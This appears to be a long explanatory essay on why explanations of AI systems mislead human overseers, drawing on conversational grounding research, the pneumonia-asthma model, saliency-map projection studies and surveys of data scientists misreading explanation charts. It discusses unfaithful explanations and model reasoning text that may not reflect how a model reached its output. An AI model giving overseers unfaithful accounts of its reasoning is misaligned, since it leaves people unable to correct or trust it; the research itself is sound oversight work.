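# Why AI explanations mislead overseers whose background models differ from the system's

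## How people reach shared understanding, and how an explanation can miss its reader

An explanation of an AI system is an account, in words, numbers or pictures, of how the system reached an output or how it tends to behave. Doctors, engineers, auditors and ordinary users read these accounts to decide whether to rely on a system, correct it or stop using it. Even a true account can mislead them, because they interpret it using their own knowledge, and the system's output may depend on facts they do not know.

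An *overseer* is a person who must judge, predict or correct an AI system's behaviour, partly from explanations of it. The *explainer* is the person, language model (a system trained on large amounts of text to produce text) or technical method (one that turns a system's calculations into charts or rankings) that produces the explanation. A *background model* is the set of existing facts, concepts and expectations that someone uses to interpret an explanation. A *misreading* is a conclusion that the reader draws from an explanation that does not support it.

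### A true statement about asthma

In the mid-1990s, a group of American researchers tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Their most accurate models were neural networks, but nobody could read the networks' calculations as rules. A less accurate system produced readable rules, including the odd rule that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying than pneumonia patients in general.

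In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), Caruana, Lou and colleagues explained why pneumonia patients with asthma had died less often than the rest. Hospitals had usually sent them straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked very well. Without hospital care, their risk is much higher. The researchers of the 1990s inferred that their neural networks had learned to associate asthma with lower risk, and feared that the networks had learned similar patterns nobody could see. They chose logistic regression because it was simpler and easier to read, although it was less accurate.

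Caruana and colleagues then trained a newer kind of readable model on the records of 14,199 pneumonia patients, of whom 1,542 had died. It has this form:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here E[y] is the predicted probability of death, and g converts it to log odds, a scale on which contributions can be added. Each xⱼ is one fact about the patient, such as age or a history of asthma, and fⱼ gives the points that this fact adds to or subtracts from the patient's score. The last sum does the same for selected pairs of facts. The constant β₀ is the starting score, about −2.2 for these patients, which corresponds to a 10 percent chance of death. A fact worth −0.5 points, for example, would lower that chance to about 6 percent. A doctor can inspect a graph of each f. The graph for asthma showed that asthma lowered the score, which matched the old rule.

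That graph describes the model accurately because it plots part of the model's own calculation. It supports the conclusion that asthma patients in these records, with the care they actually received, died less often than others, but not that asthma protects people from pneumonia or that a patient with asthma can safely go home. Caruana and colleagues warned that their models "accurately explain the predictions they make" but rest on correlation, and that because anyone can read the graphs, "it is tempting to interpret them causally".

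The project's doctors avoided the mistake because they already knew things that were not in the rule. In a 2017 talk for the American Association for the Advancement of Science, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana recalled that the researchers presented the strange rule to the doctors at a meeting. After thinking it over, the doctors judged that the pattern was probably real. Asthma patients would have gone directly to hospital or intensive care, and they probably also watch their breathing more closely and seek help sooner.

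Caruana remarked that nobody needs medical training to question the asthma rule. That is fair, but readers question it largely because it surprises them, and they have no such prompt to question less surprising patterns. In the 2015 model, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain each lowered the predicted risk too. Caruana and colleagues suspected the same cause, early and aggressive treatment, and noted that the earlier project had missed both patterns.

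Whether the model is good depends on the question. In his slides for a 2022 lecture, *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana called the unrepaired pneumonia model a good one for health insurers but said it needed repair before anyone used it to decide on treatment. An insurer wants to know how many patients will die under the usual care, while a doctor deciding on admission wants to know what would happen to a particular patient without that care. The *scope* of an explanation is the set of questions it can answer. The asthma graph's scope includes the insurer's question but not the doctor's. The case only illustrates a risk, because nobody measured how many readers would have drawn the wrong conclusion from the graph.

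### How speakers and listeners check that they understand each other

Even if the doctors had known less, they could have asked the researchers what the rule meant. Psychologists of language have studied this kind of exchange since the 1960s, and the most influential account comes from Herbert Clark at Stanford University and his co-workers. They use *common ground* to mean what people in a conversation all know and take each other to know. Speakers rely on it when they fit what they say to what the listener already knows, which Clark and Murphy (1982), in *Audience design in meaning and reference*, called *audience design*. For example, a speaker can point at an empty chair and say "That woman is named Veronica" if the listener also saw who had just been sitting there. Audience design is made harder by the *curse of knowledge*, the difficulty of setting aside what one knows when judging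 or addressing someone who knows less.

People have to maintain common ground as they talk. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, used *grounding* to mean the steps speakers take to check and establish that they have been understood well enough for their current purpose. Each contribution to a conversation has two phases. In the presentation phase, the speaker offers an utterance. In the acceptance phase, the listener either gives evidence of having understood it or asks for help, in which case the two resolve the problem before going on.

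Clark and Brennan give an example from a recorded conversation. Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car. Barbara repeats "have a car?", Alan says "yeah", and only then does she answer no. Clark and Brennan argue that, contrary to the usual view, Alan had not yet managed to ask his question when he finished the sentence, because Barbara had heard the last words but wasn't sure what he meant by them. By repeating them, she showed him exactly which words she was unsure about.

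Clark and Brennan hold that speakers look for stronger evidence of understanding than silence. A listener can provide it by nodding or murmuring "uh huh", by continuing to pay attention, or by responding in a way that makes sense only if they understood the previous turn, such as giving a fitting answer to a question. An answer that does not fit reveals the misunderstanding, and the speaker can then correct it.

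Understanding is never perfect, so the parties need a standard for when to stop clarifying. For Clark and Brennan, both must believe the listener has understood "to a criterion sufficient for current purposes". Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986), in *Referring as a collaborative process*, give the example of a man telling a woman where he lives. She will want every turning if she plans to drive there, but the name of the district is enough if she is making conversation at a party. Likewise, the insurer can understand the asthma graph well enough to price a policy, but the admitting doctor needs to understand it better before sending a patient home.

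The acceptance phase can also fail. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs point out that a listener who keeps asking questions risks offending the speaker or looking incompetent, and also wants to save effort. People therefore let things pass that they haven't understood, and sometimes pretend to understand. An overseer who nods at an explanation may likewise be letting the conversation continue without having understood it.

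### What the experiments found

Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs tested the account with objects that have no names. Two students sat on either side of an opaque screen, each with the same 12 cards showing tangram figures, abstract black shapes made from seven simple pieces. One student, the director, had the cards in a set order and had to get the other, the matcher, to arrange hers to match. They could talk as much as they liked. Eight pairs did this six times, with a new order each time.

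On the first trial, the directors needed an average of 41 words and 3.7 turns per figure. By the sixth, they needed eight words and about one turn. One director first described a figure as a person who was ice skating "except they're sticking two arms out in front" and ended up calling it "the ice skater". The matcher accepted the director's first attempt without further work in 18 percent of cases on the first trial and 84 percent on the sixth. The pairs misplaced only 2 percent of the figures.

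Neither practice nor elimination seems to fully explain why descriptions get shorter. Elimination could shorten them because each card the matcher places leaves fewer to choose from, but that should have helped equally on trials 1 and 6. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs found that descriptions shrank by 4.6 words from each position in the row to the next on trial 1, and by only 0.4 words on trial 6. Practice should also help speakers who talk into a tape recorder, but Krauss and Weinheimer had earlier found that speakers shorten their descriptions less when nobody is there to respond. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs's sample of eight pairs of Stanford students is small, but the shortening itself is well established. Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark (1992), in *Coordinating Beliefs in Conversation*, describe a pair who went from 54 words and six turns on a figure to four words and two turns, and they list several other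 studies with the same pattern.

The short labels work because of the talk that came before them. In 1996 Susan Brennan and Herbert Clark, in *Conceptual Pacts and Lexical Choice in Conversation*, proposed that partners in such tasks form a *conceptual pact*, a temporary agreement about how to think of an object. When a set of pictures of everyday things contained several shoes, "shoe" was too vague, so the partners settled on a narrower word such as "loafer". Many speakers kept saying "loafer" after the other shoes were removed, even though "shoe" would then have been enough. They were more likely to drop the narrower word when they had a new partner.

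Psychologists disagree about how closely listeners tie an agreed label to the person they agreed it with. Barr and Keysar reported in 2002 that listeners found an object just as quickly when a newcomer used the established label as when their original partner did. Metzing and Brennan found in 2003 that listeners slowed down when their original partner replaced an agreed label with a new one, but not when a newcomer used the new label. The two results are compatible, because listeners may benefit from a familiar label whoever uses it, but expect only their original partner to stick to it.

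Many words in explanations of AI systems have a history of this kind. To the people who built the pneumonia model, "risk" meant the probability of death in a set of hospital records, after whatever treatment those patients had received. They had come to share that meaning over years of work on the same data. A nurse or hospital manager who sees the word on a graph was not part of that work, and will reasonably take it in its ordinary sense, as the danger that a condition poses to a patient.

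Differences in knowledge need not prevent understanding if both sides can talk. In 1987 Ellen Isaacs and Herbert Clark, in *References in Conversation Between Experts and Novices*, asked pairs of people to put pictures of New York landmarks in order by talking to each other. Some pairs were both experts on the city, some were both novices, and some were mixed. The partners worked out each other's level of knowledge almost at once. Experts could rely on the names of buildings when talking to other experts. With novices, they described what the picture showed and often gave the name as well, so the novices learned the names and the pair became more efficient.

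The experts learned what their partners did not know from how their partners responded. Suppose a director names a skyscraper and the matcher asks whether it is the one with the sloping roof. The director can tell from her question that the name meant nothing to her and what kind of description will help, without having to guess her background model in advance.

A third person who hears a whole conversation understands less of it than the people taking part. Michael Schober and Herbert Clark showed this in *Understanding by Addressees and Overhearers* (1989), using another version of the tangram task. A director and a matcher talked freely while a silent overhearer tried to arrange the same figures from what they said. The overhearers listened to tape recordings in one experiment and sat in the same room in the other. In both, the matchers placed the figures more accurately than the overhearers,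 although everyone had heard the same words.

An attentive overhearer tends to understand less than the person addressed, so understanding must take more than decoding words. Schober and Clark argue that this is because the director and the matcher work on a description only until the matcher understands it. That description may not suit the overhearer, who cannot make them wait. *It Couldn't Help But Overhear* (2024), a paper on computer models of dialogue, draws on Clark's later definition of overhearers as spectators without rights or responsibilities in the conversation. Some overhearers listen only afterwards, for example to a recording.

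Overhearers might also do worse because they care less about the outcome. An experiment by Clark and Krych, in *Speaking while monitoring addressees for understanding*, makes it less likely that this is the only reason. Directors told builders how to assemble 10 Lego models. Some directors could see the builder's workspace, some could not, and some recorded their instructions on audiotape for the builder to follow later. Pairs were much slower when the director could not see the workspace. Builders who worked from the tapes had no chance to respond, and they made many more errors even though the instructions were meant for them.

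### The overseer as overhearer

A person who reads a one-way explanation of an AI system is in much the same position as Schober and Clark's overhearer. The reader cannot interrupt when a word is unclear, has not worked out with the explainer what the terms mean, and cannot show the explainer what is missing. The builder with a tape is a closer parallel in one respect, because the tape, like most explanations, was meant for the person using it.

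Writing has strengths that overheard speech lacks. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs describe a "principle of distant responsibility", by which writers try to make sure that absent readers should be able to understand them. Writers also have time to revise with those readers in mind, and readers can reread. How much this helps depends on how well the writer has pictured the reader. It helps least with *reasoning text*, the step-by-step text that a language model writes before its answer. Overseers often read this text for signs of what the system is doing, but the model may have produced it only to reach an answer. In a chat, the overseer can reply to the model, though experiments are needed to test whether the two then build common ground.

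The comparison is also limited because the experimenters in the tangram task checked the cards after every trial and told the students which ones were wrong. An overseer rarely gets such a check. The manager who reads the asthma graph and sends patients home would learn of the mistake if patients died and someone connected their deaths to that decision.

### Unfaithful explanations and misread ones

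So far, this section has assumed that the explanation is true, but many are not. A *faithful explanation* correctly describes how the system reached its output. Faithfulness doesn't depend on the reader, who can still misunderstand a faithful explanation. The two problems are easy to confuse because an overseer ends up with a false belief whether the explanation is unfaithful or misunderstood. A graph has no speaker whose meaning the reader could recover, so understanding it correctly means drawing the conclusions that the method used to produce it supports.

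The two questions have four possible combinations of answers, which the table illustrates with pneumonia cases. Only the doctor who understands the asthma graph resembles anyone in the real project; the other cases are invented.

| | Reader takes it as meant | Reader misreads it |
|---|---|---|
| **Faithful explanation** | A doctor sees that asthma lowers the score, thinks of intensive care, and has the model corrected before using it for admissions. | A manager sees the same graph and concludes that asthma patients can go home. |
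| **Unfaithful explanation** | A neural network lowers the risk for asthma, but its explanation lists only age and blood pressure. A doctor understands the list and believes that the network ignores asthma. | The explanation wrongly states that the network raises the score for asthma. A reader who takes a high score for a good sign expects the network to rate asthma patients as safe. |

A more accurate graph would not help the manager, who already has an accurate one but lacks a fact about hospitals. The doctor with the incomplete list has the opposite problem. Carefully clarifying what "blood pressure" means would only make this doctor more confident in a false picture, so good grounding can entrench an unfaithful explanation.

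Researchers often measure understanding with a *prediction test*, in which the reader of an explanation must predict what the system will do. The reader who mistakes the direction of the score would pass despite the mistake, because two errors cancel and the prediction comes out right. A failed prediction is just as hard to interpret on its own, because it may come from a false explanation or from a true one that the reader misunderstood. To tell these apart, an experimenter needs some independent knowledge of how the system works. Caruana and colleagues had that knowledge because their model's graphs showed exactly how it calculated its predictions, but such knowledge is much harder to get for a large neural network.

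Researchers have offered four accounts of where explanations fail:

- On one account the failure lies in the reader, who fills the gaps in an explanation with assumptions about how a sensible person would have reached the same output.
- Another account puts it in the explainer, who misjudges what the reader knows and leaves out the fact that the reader needed, as the asthma rule left out intensive care.
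- A third traces it to a lack of shared concepts: the system may sort the world into categories for which people have no words, so that any wording the reader can follow is only approximate.
- The last holds that the explanation was never true of the system, in which case even a perfect reader would come away with a false belief.

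## The view that readers interpret an AI system by their own reasoning

People predicting a stranger's choice usually start from what they would choose themselves. The first of the four accounts holds that overseers do the same with AI systems. They read an explanation as if it came from someone who reasons as they do, so a true explanation misleads them whenever the system reasoned differently.

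On this view, a careful reader can be misled by a sound explanation, which is a large part of the view's appeal. People can usually guess other people's reasons by consulting their own, because people tend to share reasons. With an AI system, this habit misleads overseers when the system differs from them, and those are the cases in which they most need an explanation.

### A formula for reading a saliency map

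Most statements of this view are too vague to test, but Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022) made it testable in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*. They used saliency maps, which mark the parts of an image that most influenced a system's classification. The reader sees a photograph with its map and must say which of two labels the system gave the photograph.

On their theory, the reader begins with a prior, the probability they would give each label before seeing the map. Because people expect the system to classify as they would, the prior is roughly what they would decide themselves. The reader then compares the map with the maps they would have drawn to justify each label. If it looks like their own idea of the evidence for "toaster", they come to think that the system answered "toaster". Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a belief in the light of evidence, combines the two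 steps:

P(c | e, x) = p(e | c, x) · P(c | x) / Σ p(e | c′, x) · P(c′ | x)

Here x is the photograph, e is the saliency map and c is a label. P(c | x) is the prior, and P(c | e, x) is the reader's belief, after seeing the map, that the system chose c. The sum runs over all the labels on offer, so that the beliefs add up to 1. The remaining term, the likelihood p(e | c, x), measures how readily the reader would have given this map as their own explanation for label c:

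p(e | c, x) = λ · exp(−λ(1 − similarity))

The similarity between the system's map and the reader's own is their cosine similarity, with each map treated as a list of pixel values. It is 1 when both maps mark the same pixels in the same proportions, and 0 when they do not overlap. The likelihood is highest when the maps agree and falls exponentially as they diverge, with λ setting how steep the fall is. Yang and colleagues took this exponential shape from the psychologist Roger Shepard, who argued in 1987 that people's tendency to generalise from one thing to another falls roughly exponentially as the two become less alike.

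With only two labels, the λ in front cancels and the rule becomes simpler:

odds after seeing the map = odds before × exp(λ(s₁ − s₂))

where s₁ and s₂ are the map's similarities to the reader's own maps for the two labels. Only the difference between them counts. If a map looks equally unlike both of the reader's own maps, the reader goes on believing what they believed before, however much the map reveals about the system.

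An invented case shows how a faithful map can mislead. A photograph shows a canoe on a lake, and the labels on offer are "canoe" and "lakeshore". The system answered "canoe", but because of the water, since nearly every canoe in its training photographs was afloat. Its saliency map correctly marks the water. The reader would also have said "canoe" and gives that answer a prior of 0.8. To justify "canoe", however, the reader would have marked the hull, and would have marked the water only to justify "lakeshore". The system's map therefore has a similarity of 0.2 to the reader's map for "canoe" and 0.7 to the reader's map for "lakeshore". With λ = 5, prior times likelihood comes to:

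- canoe: 0.8 × 5 × exp(−5 × 0.8) ≈ 0.8 × 0.092 ≈ 0.073
- lakeshore: 0.2 × 5 × exp(−5 × 0.3) ≈ 0.2 × 1.116 ≈ 0.223

The accurate map lowers the reader's belief in "canoe", the right answer, from 0.8 to 0.073 / (0.073 + 0.223), or about 0.25, so a reader who was right before seeing the map now predicts wrongly. A false map that marked the hull, with similarities of 0.9 for "canoe" and 0.1 for "lakeshore", would have raised belief in "canoe" above 0.99. The size of the drop depends heavily on λ. At λ = 1, the accurate map would lower belief in "canoe" only to about 0.71, and the reader would still predict correctly.

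### What readers did with real maps

Yang and colleagues tested the theory on 89 photographs, of which an image classifier called ResNet-50 had labelled 30 correctly and 59 wrongly. Participants predicted which of two labels the classifier had chosen. One label was always the true one. The other was the classifier's wrong answer or, where it had been right, a label it easily confused with the true one. A group of 41 people made predictions without maps, which gave the researchers the prior, and another 46 people made predictions with maps. Two further groups, of 65 and 72 people, outlined the regions that mattered for one label or the other, and the researchers used the averages of these drawings as a proxy for the maps that readers would have drawn.

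People without maps expected the system to give the true label 73 percent of the time. They therefore predicted its answer about 86 percent of the time on photographs it had labelled correctly, but only about 33 percent of the time on those it had mislabelled. The maps raised the score on mislabelled photographs by 14 percentage points and slightly lowered it on the others. The theory predicts this pattern, since readers' expectations need the most correction where the system differs from them. Even with maps, people predicted the system's mistakes slightly less than half the time, which is no better than guessing between the two labels.

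On 33 of the 89 photographs, the map made predictions worse. Yang and colleagues attribute this to poor maps, and some were blurry. But they made each map by covering the photograph with 1,000 random masks and recording how strongly the system still favoured the label, so the maps did reflect the system's behaviour. According to the theory, an accurate map can also mislead, as with the canoe. Without a separate measure of each map's faithfulness, nobody can tell how many of the 33 maps were bad and how many were good but misread.

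Across the photographs, the formula's predictions of how often people would be right had a rank correlation of 0.86 with how often they were right. That figure slightly overstates the support for the theory, because the formula takes as its prior the answers people gave to the same photographs without maps, and those answers alone would produce some correlation. Comparing the maps improved the predictions further, which is a fairer test of the theory. The full formula's mean squared error was 0.014 lower than that of the prior alone (95 percent confidence interval 0.004 to 0.024). The full formula also predicted answers better than a version that measured similarity by raw pixel differences and a version in which the likelihood did not fall steadily with dissimilarity.

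The study is limited to saliency maps on photographs, and in practice an overseer rarely knows that the system gave one of exactly two answers. The researchers also estimated λ from the answers of the people who saw the maps, so the theory alone cannot predict how strongly a map will sway a new group of readers.

A less obvious weakness is that no participant both drew maps and predicted answers. The theory is about individuals who project their own reasoning, but the study compares averages over different groups. The drawing instructions also differed between labels. Participants outlined the object for the true label, but for the other label they outlined what they believed "the robot" had attended to.

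The 73 percent figure also does not by itself show that people projected their own reasoning onto the system. The true label was usually what they would have said themselves, but they may have expected it from the system simply because they thought the system was good. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people tend to overestimate how well AI agents perform relative to themselves, and someone who thinks a system is better than they are is not just imagining themselves in its place. People also expected an AI agent that was good at one thing to be good at others, even after seeing evidence to the contrary.

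Projection also complicates the prediction test. Readers in the photograph study could predict most of the system's correct answers without any explanation, so a high score on photographs the system got right is weak evidence that they understood it. For this reason, *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) used a prediction task in which neither subject knowledge nor visual intuition could help. Anyone who did better than chance must have learned something about the system's rule.

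### Projection where no answer is correct

An experimenter needs questions without a right answer to separate projection from trust in the machine's accuracy. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2025) used economic choices, such as how much to gamble or give away. In January 2025, 300 Americans made nine of these choices for themselves, then predicted what an AI chatbot would choose on behalf of a human user in the same nine problems and one more. Participants earned a bonus for each prediction close to the average choice of GPT-4o, then a leading language model from OpenAI.

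The averages for four of the problems, in tokens worth a tenth of a cent each, show how the predictions went wrong:

| Choice | What people chose | What people predicted for the AI | What GPT-4o chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount to bet out of 100, with a 35% chance of tripling it | 32 | 36 | 12 |
| Amount to bet out of 200, with a 50% chance of getting back 2.5 times as much | 92 | 97 | 123 |
| Amount in 60 days that is worth as much as 150 in 30 days | 300 | 282 | 175 |
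| Amount to give a stranger out of 100 | 27 | 32 | 49 |

In every problem, the average prediction was much closer to people's choices than to GPT-4o's. In the first gamble, people expected the AI to bet slightly more than they did, but it bet far less.

He and colleagues separate two mistakes in these answers. *Anthropomorphic projection* is expecting the system to choose as people in general do, and *self-projection* is expecting it to choose as oneself does. Their model of what a person predicts is:

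prediction = ρ · (own choice) + (1 − ρ) · (average human choice) + r · b

where b is the gap between the system's actual choice and the average human one. A person with an accurate picture has ρ = 0 and r = 1. As r falls towards 0, predictions ignore what is peculiar to the system, and as ρ rises towards 1, they follow the person's own tastes. The data ruled out both the absence of self-projection and the absence of anthropomorphic projection. Within a single problem, people who gave more away themselves expected the AI to give more away.

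Trust in the machine's accuracy cannot easily explain that last result. The AI's average choice was the same for everyone, so people with different tastes could not all be right about it. People who know little about a system may still be reasonable to start from their own preferences, particularly when the system acts for a human user. In a September 2025 follow-up, 300 new participants predicted other people's choices and projected their own preferences to a similar degree. But they were considerably more accurate, because other people's choices were closer to their own than the AI's were.

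Newer models may choose more like people than GPT-4o did, which would shrink the errors in the table. He and colleagues expect self-projection to last longer, because it depends on differences among readers, not on the model's behavior. They also show mathematically that a better-aligned system can leave its users worse off, because users who underestimate how far the system departs from human choices may respond to a modest improvement by delegating decisions they should still make themselves.

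This is the best evidence so far for the first half of the theory, the prior. The experiment did not test the second half, because participants saw no explanations.

### Readers with nothing to project

In *CoAX*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) studied how people use explanations. Readers were given five facts about each case and had to predict how a system had classified wines, patches of forest or people's incomes. The labels were just "Label 1" and "Label 2", and the researchers had picked subjects on which prior knowledge would matter little, so readers had few opinions of their own to project onto the system.

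The researchers asked 20 students to think aloud, then collected predictions from 335 people online. Some saw an *importance* chart, in which a longer bar meant a fact had mattered more. Others saw an *attribution* chart, which also showed the label each fact favoured, and a third group saw no explanation. The researchers used the think-aloud sessions to build a computer model of several ways people might reach an answer, and worked out which way best matched each person's predictions.

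Apart from the 14 percent or so who seemed to answer at random, everyone shown an attribution chart used roughly the same method, adding up the bars for each label and choosing the label with the larger total. People shown an importance chart used several methods. Most commonly, they recalled from earlier examples which label each fact tended to support, then added up the bars. In 22 to 35 percent of sessions, depending on the subject, people appeared to ignore the chart and rely on a few facts that had seemed to matter before. In 3 to 7 percent, they looked for patterns in the importance scores alone. One student decided that a wine was type 1 if "Vinegar Taint" was more important than alcohol, regardless of the amounts of either.

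That student misread the chart without assuming that the system thought like a person. The computer model in *CoAX* uses the same exponential fall with dissimilarity as the projection theory, but its readers compare a new case with cases they remember, not with an explanation they would have given. Both theories may be right in different situations, since people can project when they have their own view of a photograph or a gamble, but have to learn from examples when the labels are anonymous. Bin Rawshan and colleagues compared their model only with standard machine-learning methods, not with the projection theory. Their model outperformed those methods throughout on one measure of fit, but for the attribution chart it did not do so on a second measure that penalizes complexity more heavily.

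These results are a problem for the view that the failure lies entirely with the reader. Similar people interpreted one chart consistently but interpreted the importance chart in several conflicting ways, because it didn't show which label each fact favoured.

### Reading purposes into a machine

The saliency-map theory covers only which output a reader expects. An explanation also raises the question of why, and here people seem to bring ready-made categories. Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior*, drew on research into how people ordinarily explain one another's actions. *Folk concepts of behaviour* are the categories they use to do so, and Jacovi and colleagues distinguish three:

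- An *internal representation* is how the actor takes the world to be, or what the actor wants. A man robs a bank because he needs money.
- A *representation cause* is something in the world that produced this state of mind, such as an illness that the man needs money to treat.
- An *external cause* affects the result without affecting the actor's mind. The robbery succeeds because the alarm is faulty.

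In one example, a self-driving car crashes into a wall. The speed limit was 20 kilometres an hour, but the car was doing 50 because debris on its camera had made its software read the sign as 50. The car then hit a bump that it could not have detected, and left the road. A reader may infer that the software "thought" the limit was 50 and meant to obey it. The real sign, the camera and the debris are representation causes, since with a clean camera the software would have read the sign differently. The bump is an external cause, since without it the car would not have crashed but the software would still have misread the sign.

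Suppose the only explanation of this crash is a saliency map that marks the speed sign. The map is faithful, because the sign did determine the car's speed, but it doesn't show how the software classified the sign. An overseer who can see that the sign reads 20 may well conclude that the car recognised the limit and broke it, as a reckless driver would, and then try to fix the wrong part of the system. Jacovi and colleagues reviewed a wide range of explanation methods and judged that each left out at least one part of the account, which readers may then fill in.

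Readers can make the same mistake with highlighted text. People highlight a passage because it defines a term, or because they might forget it, do not understand it or disagree with it. When an explanation method highlights words in a document, it does so because they affected the system's output, and it need not share any of these human purposes. Readers who have spent years marking up documents may find it hard not to assume that it does.

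The paper illustrates its argument with examples but does not measure how often readers make such mistakes. Older evidence supports its starting point. In 1944, Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel found that people described simple moving shapes as if they had human motives. *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior* (2024) reported the tendency its title describes, based on a study in which some participants wrote explanations of self-driving cars' decisions and others rated those explanations.

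The argument is weakest in its test of success. Jacovi and colleagues count an explanation as successful if it gives the reader a *coherent* picture of the system, one that further observations do not contradict. Faithfulness helps but is not required. They reason that nobody can fully check an explanation of a large neural network against its workings, and that people accept one another's explanations on the same terms. But a coherent picture can be false, and *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* points out that an incorrect explanation can lead people to a coherent understanding of the wrong feature. An overseer who rarely sees the system do anything surprising could keep a false picture like this for a long time.

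### Whether expertise protects the reader

If people misread an AI system because they assume it reasons as people do, training in how AI works should reduce the misreading. In a study of generative AI users, He and colleagues found no such effect. More experienced users did not predict the model's choices more accurately, and the extent of their self-projection varied little with experience. However, using a chatbot a few days a week is different from being trained to build one, and the main studies of trained readers are older.

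Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2021), in *The Who in Explainable AI*, compared 96 students on a university AI course with 53 people with no knowledge of AI or programming. Both groups watched videos of three robots crossing a field of rolling boulders and a river of lava to fetch food. The robots moved identically and differed only in their commentary. One gave reasons in everyday English, one announced each move ("I will move right"), and one displayed unlabelled numbers. The numbers were the robot's estimates of how much future reward each available move would bring, so they showed which move it rated highest but not why.

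Both groups read too much into the numbers, for different reasons. Some people without AI training thought the robot was intelligent because they could not follow it. The AI students took the numbers as a sign of logical method, and many thought the numbers would help find faults if the robot failed, even though they could not say what the numbers meant. They ranked the robot with the numbers as more intelligent than the one that announced its moves, but found it harder to understand. People without training ranked the two about equally for intelligence.

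A few students worked out that the numbers were scores for possible moves, so their training was of some use. But most seem to have assumed that the numbers served the purpose an engineer would have in printing them. That is still projection, by people with a different background. Ehsan and colleagues measured impressions, not understanding, and second- or third-hand familiarity from a course falls short of professional experience.

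The best evidence on data scientists who build such systems for a living comes from *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), in which Kaur, Nori, Caruana and colleagues tested them with two tools. One displays the same kind of additive model that Caruana had used for pneumonia. The other, SHAP, assigns each fact a share of the credit for a more complex model's prediction.

The researchers gave 11 data scientists at a large technology company a model that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. They had set up six problems of the kind data scientists meet at work. For instance, they had replaced the ages of a tenth of the high earners with 38, the average age, which produced a spike at 38 in the charts. On average, participants noticed 2.5 of the six problems, and only four of the 11 noticed anything odd about age. One said that 38 seemed to have the strongest positive influence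 on income and added, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Participants rated their confidence that they understood the charts at an average of 5.6 out of 7.

A survey of 197 data scientists then looked at how well people understood the charts. Only 5.6 percent could accurately describe what the scores meant on the charts for individual predictions, and 1.9 percent could do so for the charts of overall importance. Roughly half of the respondents saw scrambled charts, in which the names of the most and least influential facts were swapped. They had less confidence in the model than people who saw the true charts, but they were just as confident that the explanations were reasonable and just as willing to use the model.

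Many participants used their own knowledge of working life to interpret the charts. One, who saw the true charts, thought the model was right to predict higher earnings for widowed people because they are more likely to inherit, although inheritance did not appear in the chart. Knowledge of the subject had helped the doctors by giving them a reason to doubt the asthma rule, but it gave this participant a reason to believe the model.

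In the survey, people who had worked with machine learning for longer read the charts more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model. Kaur and colleagues did not plan this analysis in advance, and it shows only a correlation. The exceptions suggest that years in the field matter less than understanding the particular tool. One respondent with two months' experience worried that the spike in age described a group of people who would soon grow older. Another, with four years' experience, saw no warning signs in a set of scrambled charts.

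Researchers know least about readers who are experts in the subject rather than in AI. Kaufman and Kirsh (2022), in *Cognitive Differences in Human and AI Explanation*, asked 13 radiologists and trainee radiologists to explain chest x-rays of patients who might have COVID-19. They typically pointed to a region, named what they saw there in medical terms such as "ground-glass opacity", said which illness it suggested and how sure they were, and sometimes recommended a next step. Their explanations averaged about 110 words for a senior radiologist and 280 for a medical student. The usual explanation from an AI system for x-rays is a heat map, which only marks regions.

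According to the projection theory, a radiologist would read a heat map by asking what they would have seen in the marked region, and would fill in the missing reasoning from their own training. This should work when the system relied on the same opacity as the radiologist, and fail when it relied on something else in the region, such as a texture no radiologist would notice. Kaufman and Kirsh did not test this, because their participants explained x-rays and did not interpret an AI system's explanations. To test it, researchers would have to give radiologists heat maps whose basis was already known and ask them to predict the system's next diagnosis.

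## The view that explainers misjudge what their readers know

A doctor explaining the asthma rule to a hospital manager could easily leave out the role of intensive care, because the doctor's colleagues all know about it already. On this view, the doctor is at fault for the omission, because the manager takes the rule at face value and only the doctor could have seen that it would mislead.

Explainers project too, assuming that readers know the same facts they do, much as readers assume that a system shares their reasons. Blaming the explainer also has practical appeal, because the explainer has the missing fact and need only mention it, whereas overseers can hardly notice that an explanation lacks a fact they have never heard of.

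The doctor may not know what the manager knows, in which case someone can tell the doctor. The curse of knowledge is harder to correct, because people who have it may know that a reader lacks a fact and still expect the reader to reason as if they knew it.

### How large the bias is in people

Economists used to assume that people who know more than others can work out what the others will think. Camerer, Loewenstein and Weber (1989) tested this assumption in *The Curse of Knowledge in Economic Settings* and called the failure to do so the "curse of knowledge", a term Robin Hogarth suggested.

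They describe it with a simple formula. Let X be a quantity such as a company's earnings, I₀ the information that a less informed person has, and I₁ the information of someone who knows all of that and more. E(X | I₀) is the best forecast of X from I₀. The better-informed person has to guess that forecast, and should do so by ignoring everything extra in I₁. Camerer and colleagues suppose that people instead end up somewhere in between:

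guess = w · E(X | I₁) + (1 − w) · E(X | I₀)

A person with w = 0 ignores the extra information completely, and a person with w = 1 treats everyone else as having it. Suppose a company earned $3.00 a share, and people who did not know this predicted $4.00. Someone who knows the true figure and guesses that the others predicted $3.50 has w = 0.5.

To measure w, the researchers gave 51 Wharton students reports on eight real companies, including their earnings for 1970 to 1979, and asked them to predict the 1980 earnings. Two other groups of nine students each then saw the same reports and the actual 1980 earnings. They traded certificates that paid the average of the earlier students' predictions, so traders who let the actual earnings influence their bids stood to lose money. Prices still settled between the average prediction and the actual earnings.

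Another 32 students, at the University of Chicago, made the same guesses without trading and earned a dollar for each one within 10 percent of the right answer. Thirteen of them learned the right answer after every guess, but they were no less biased than the 19 who did not. The traders' bias was about half that of people guessing alone, although the difference was statistically significant for only three of the eight companies. The less biased traders seem to have influenced prices slightly more because they traded a little more often.

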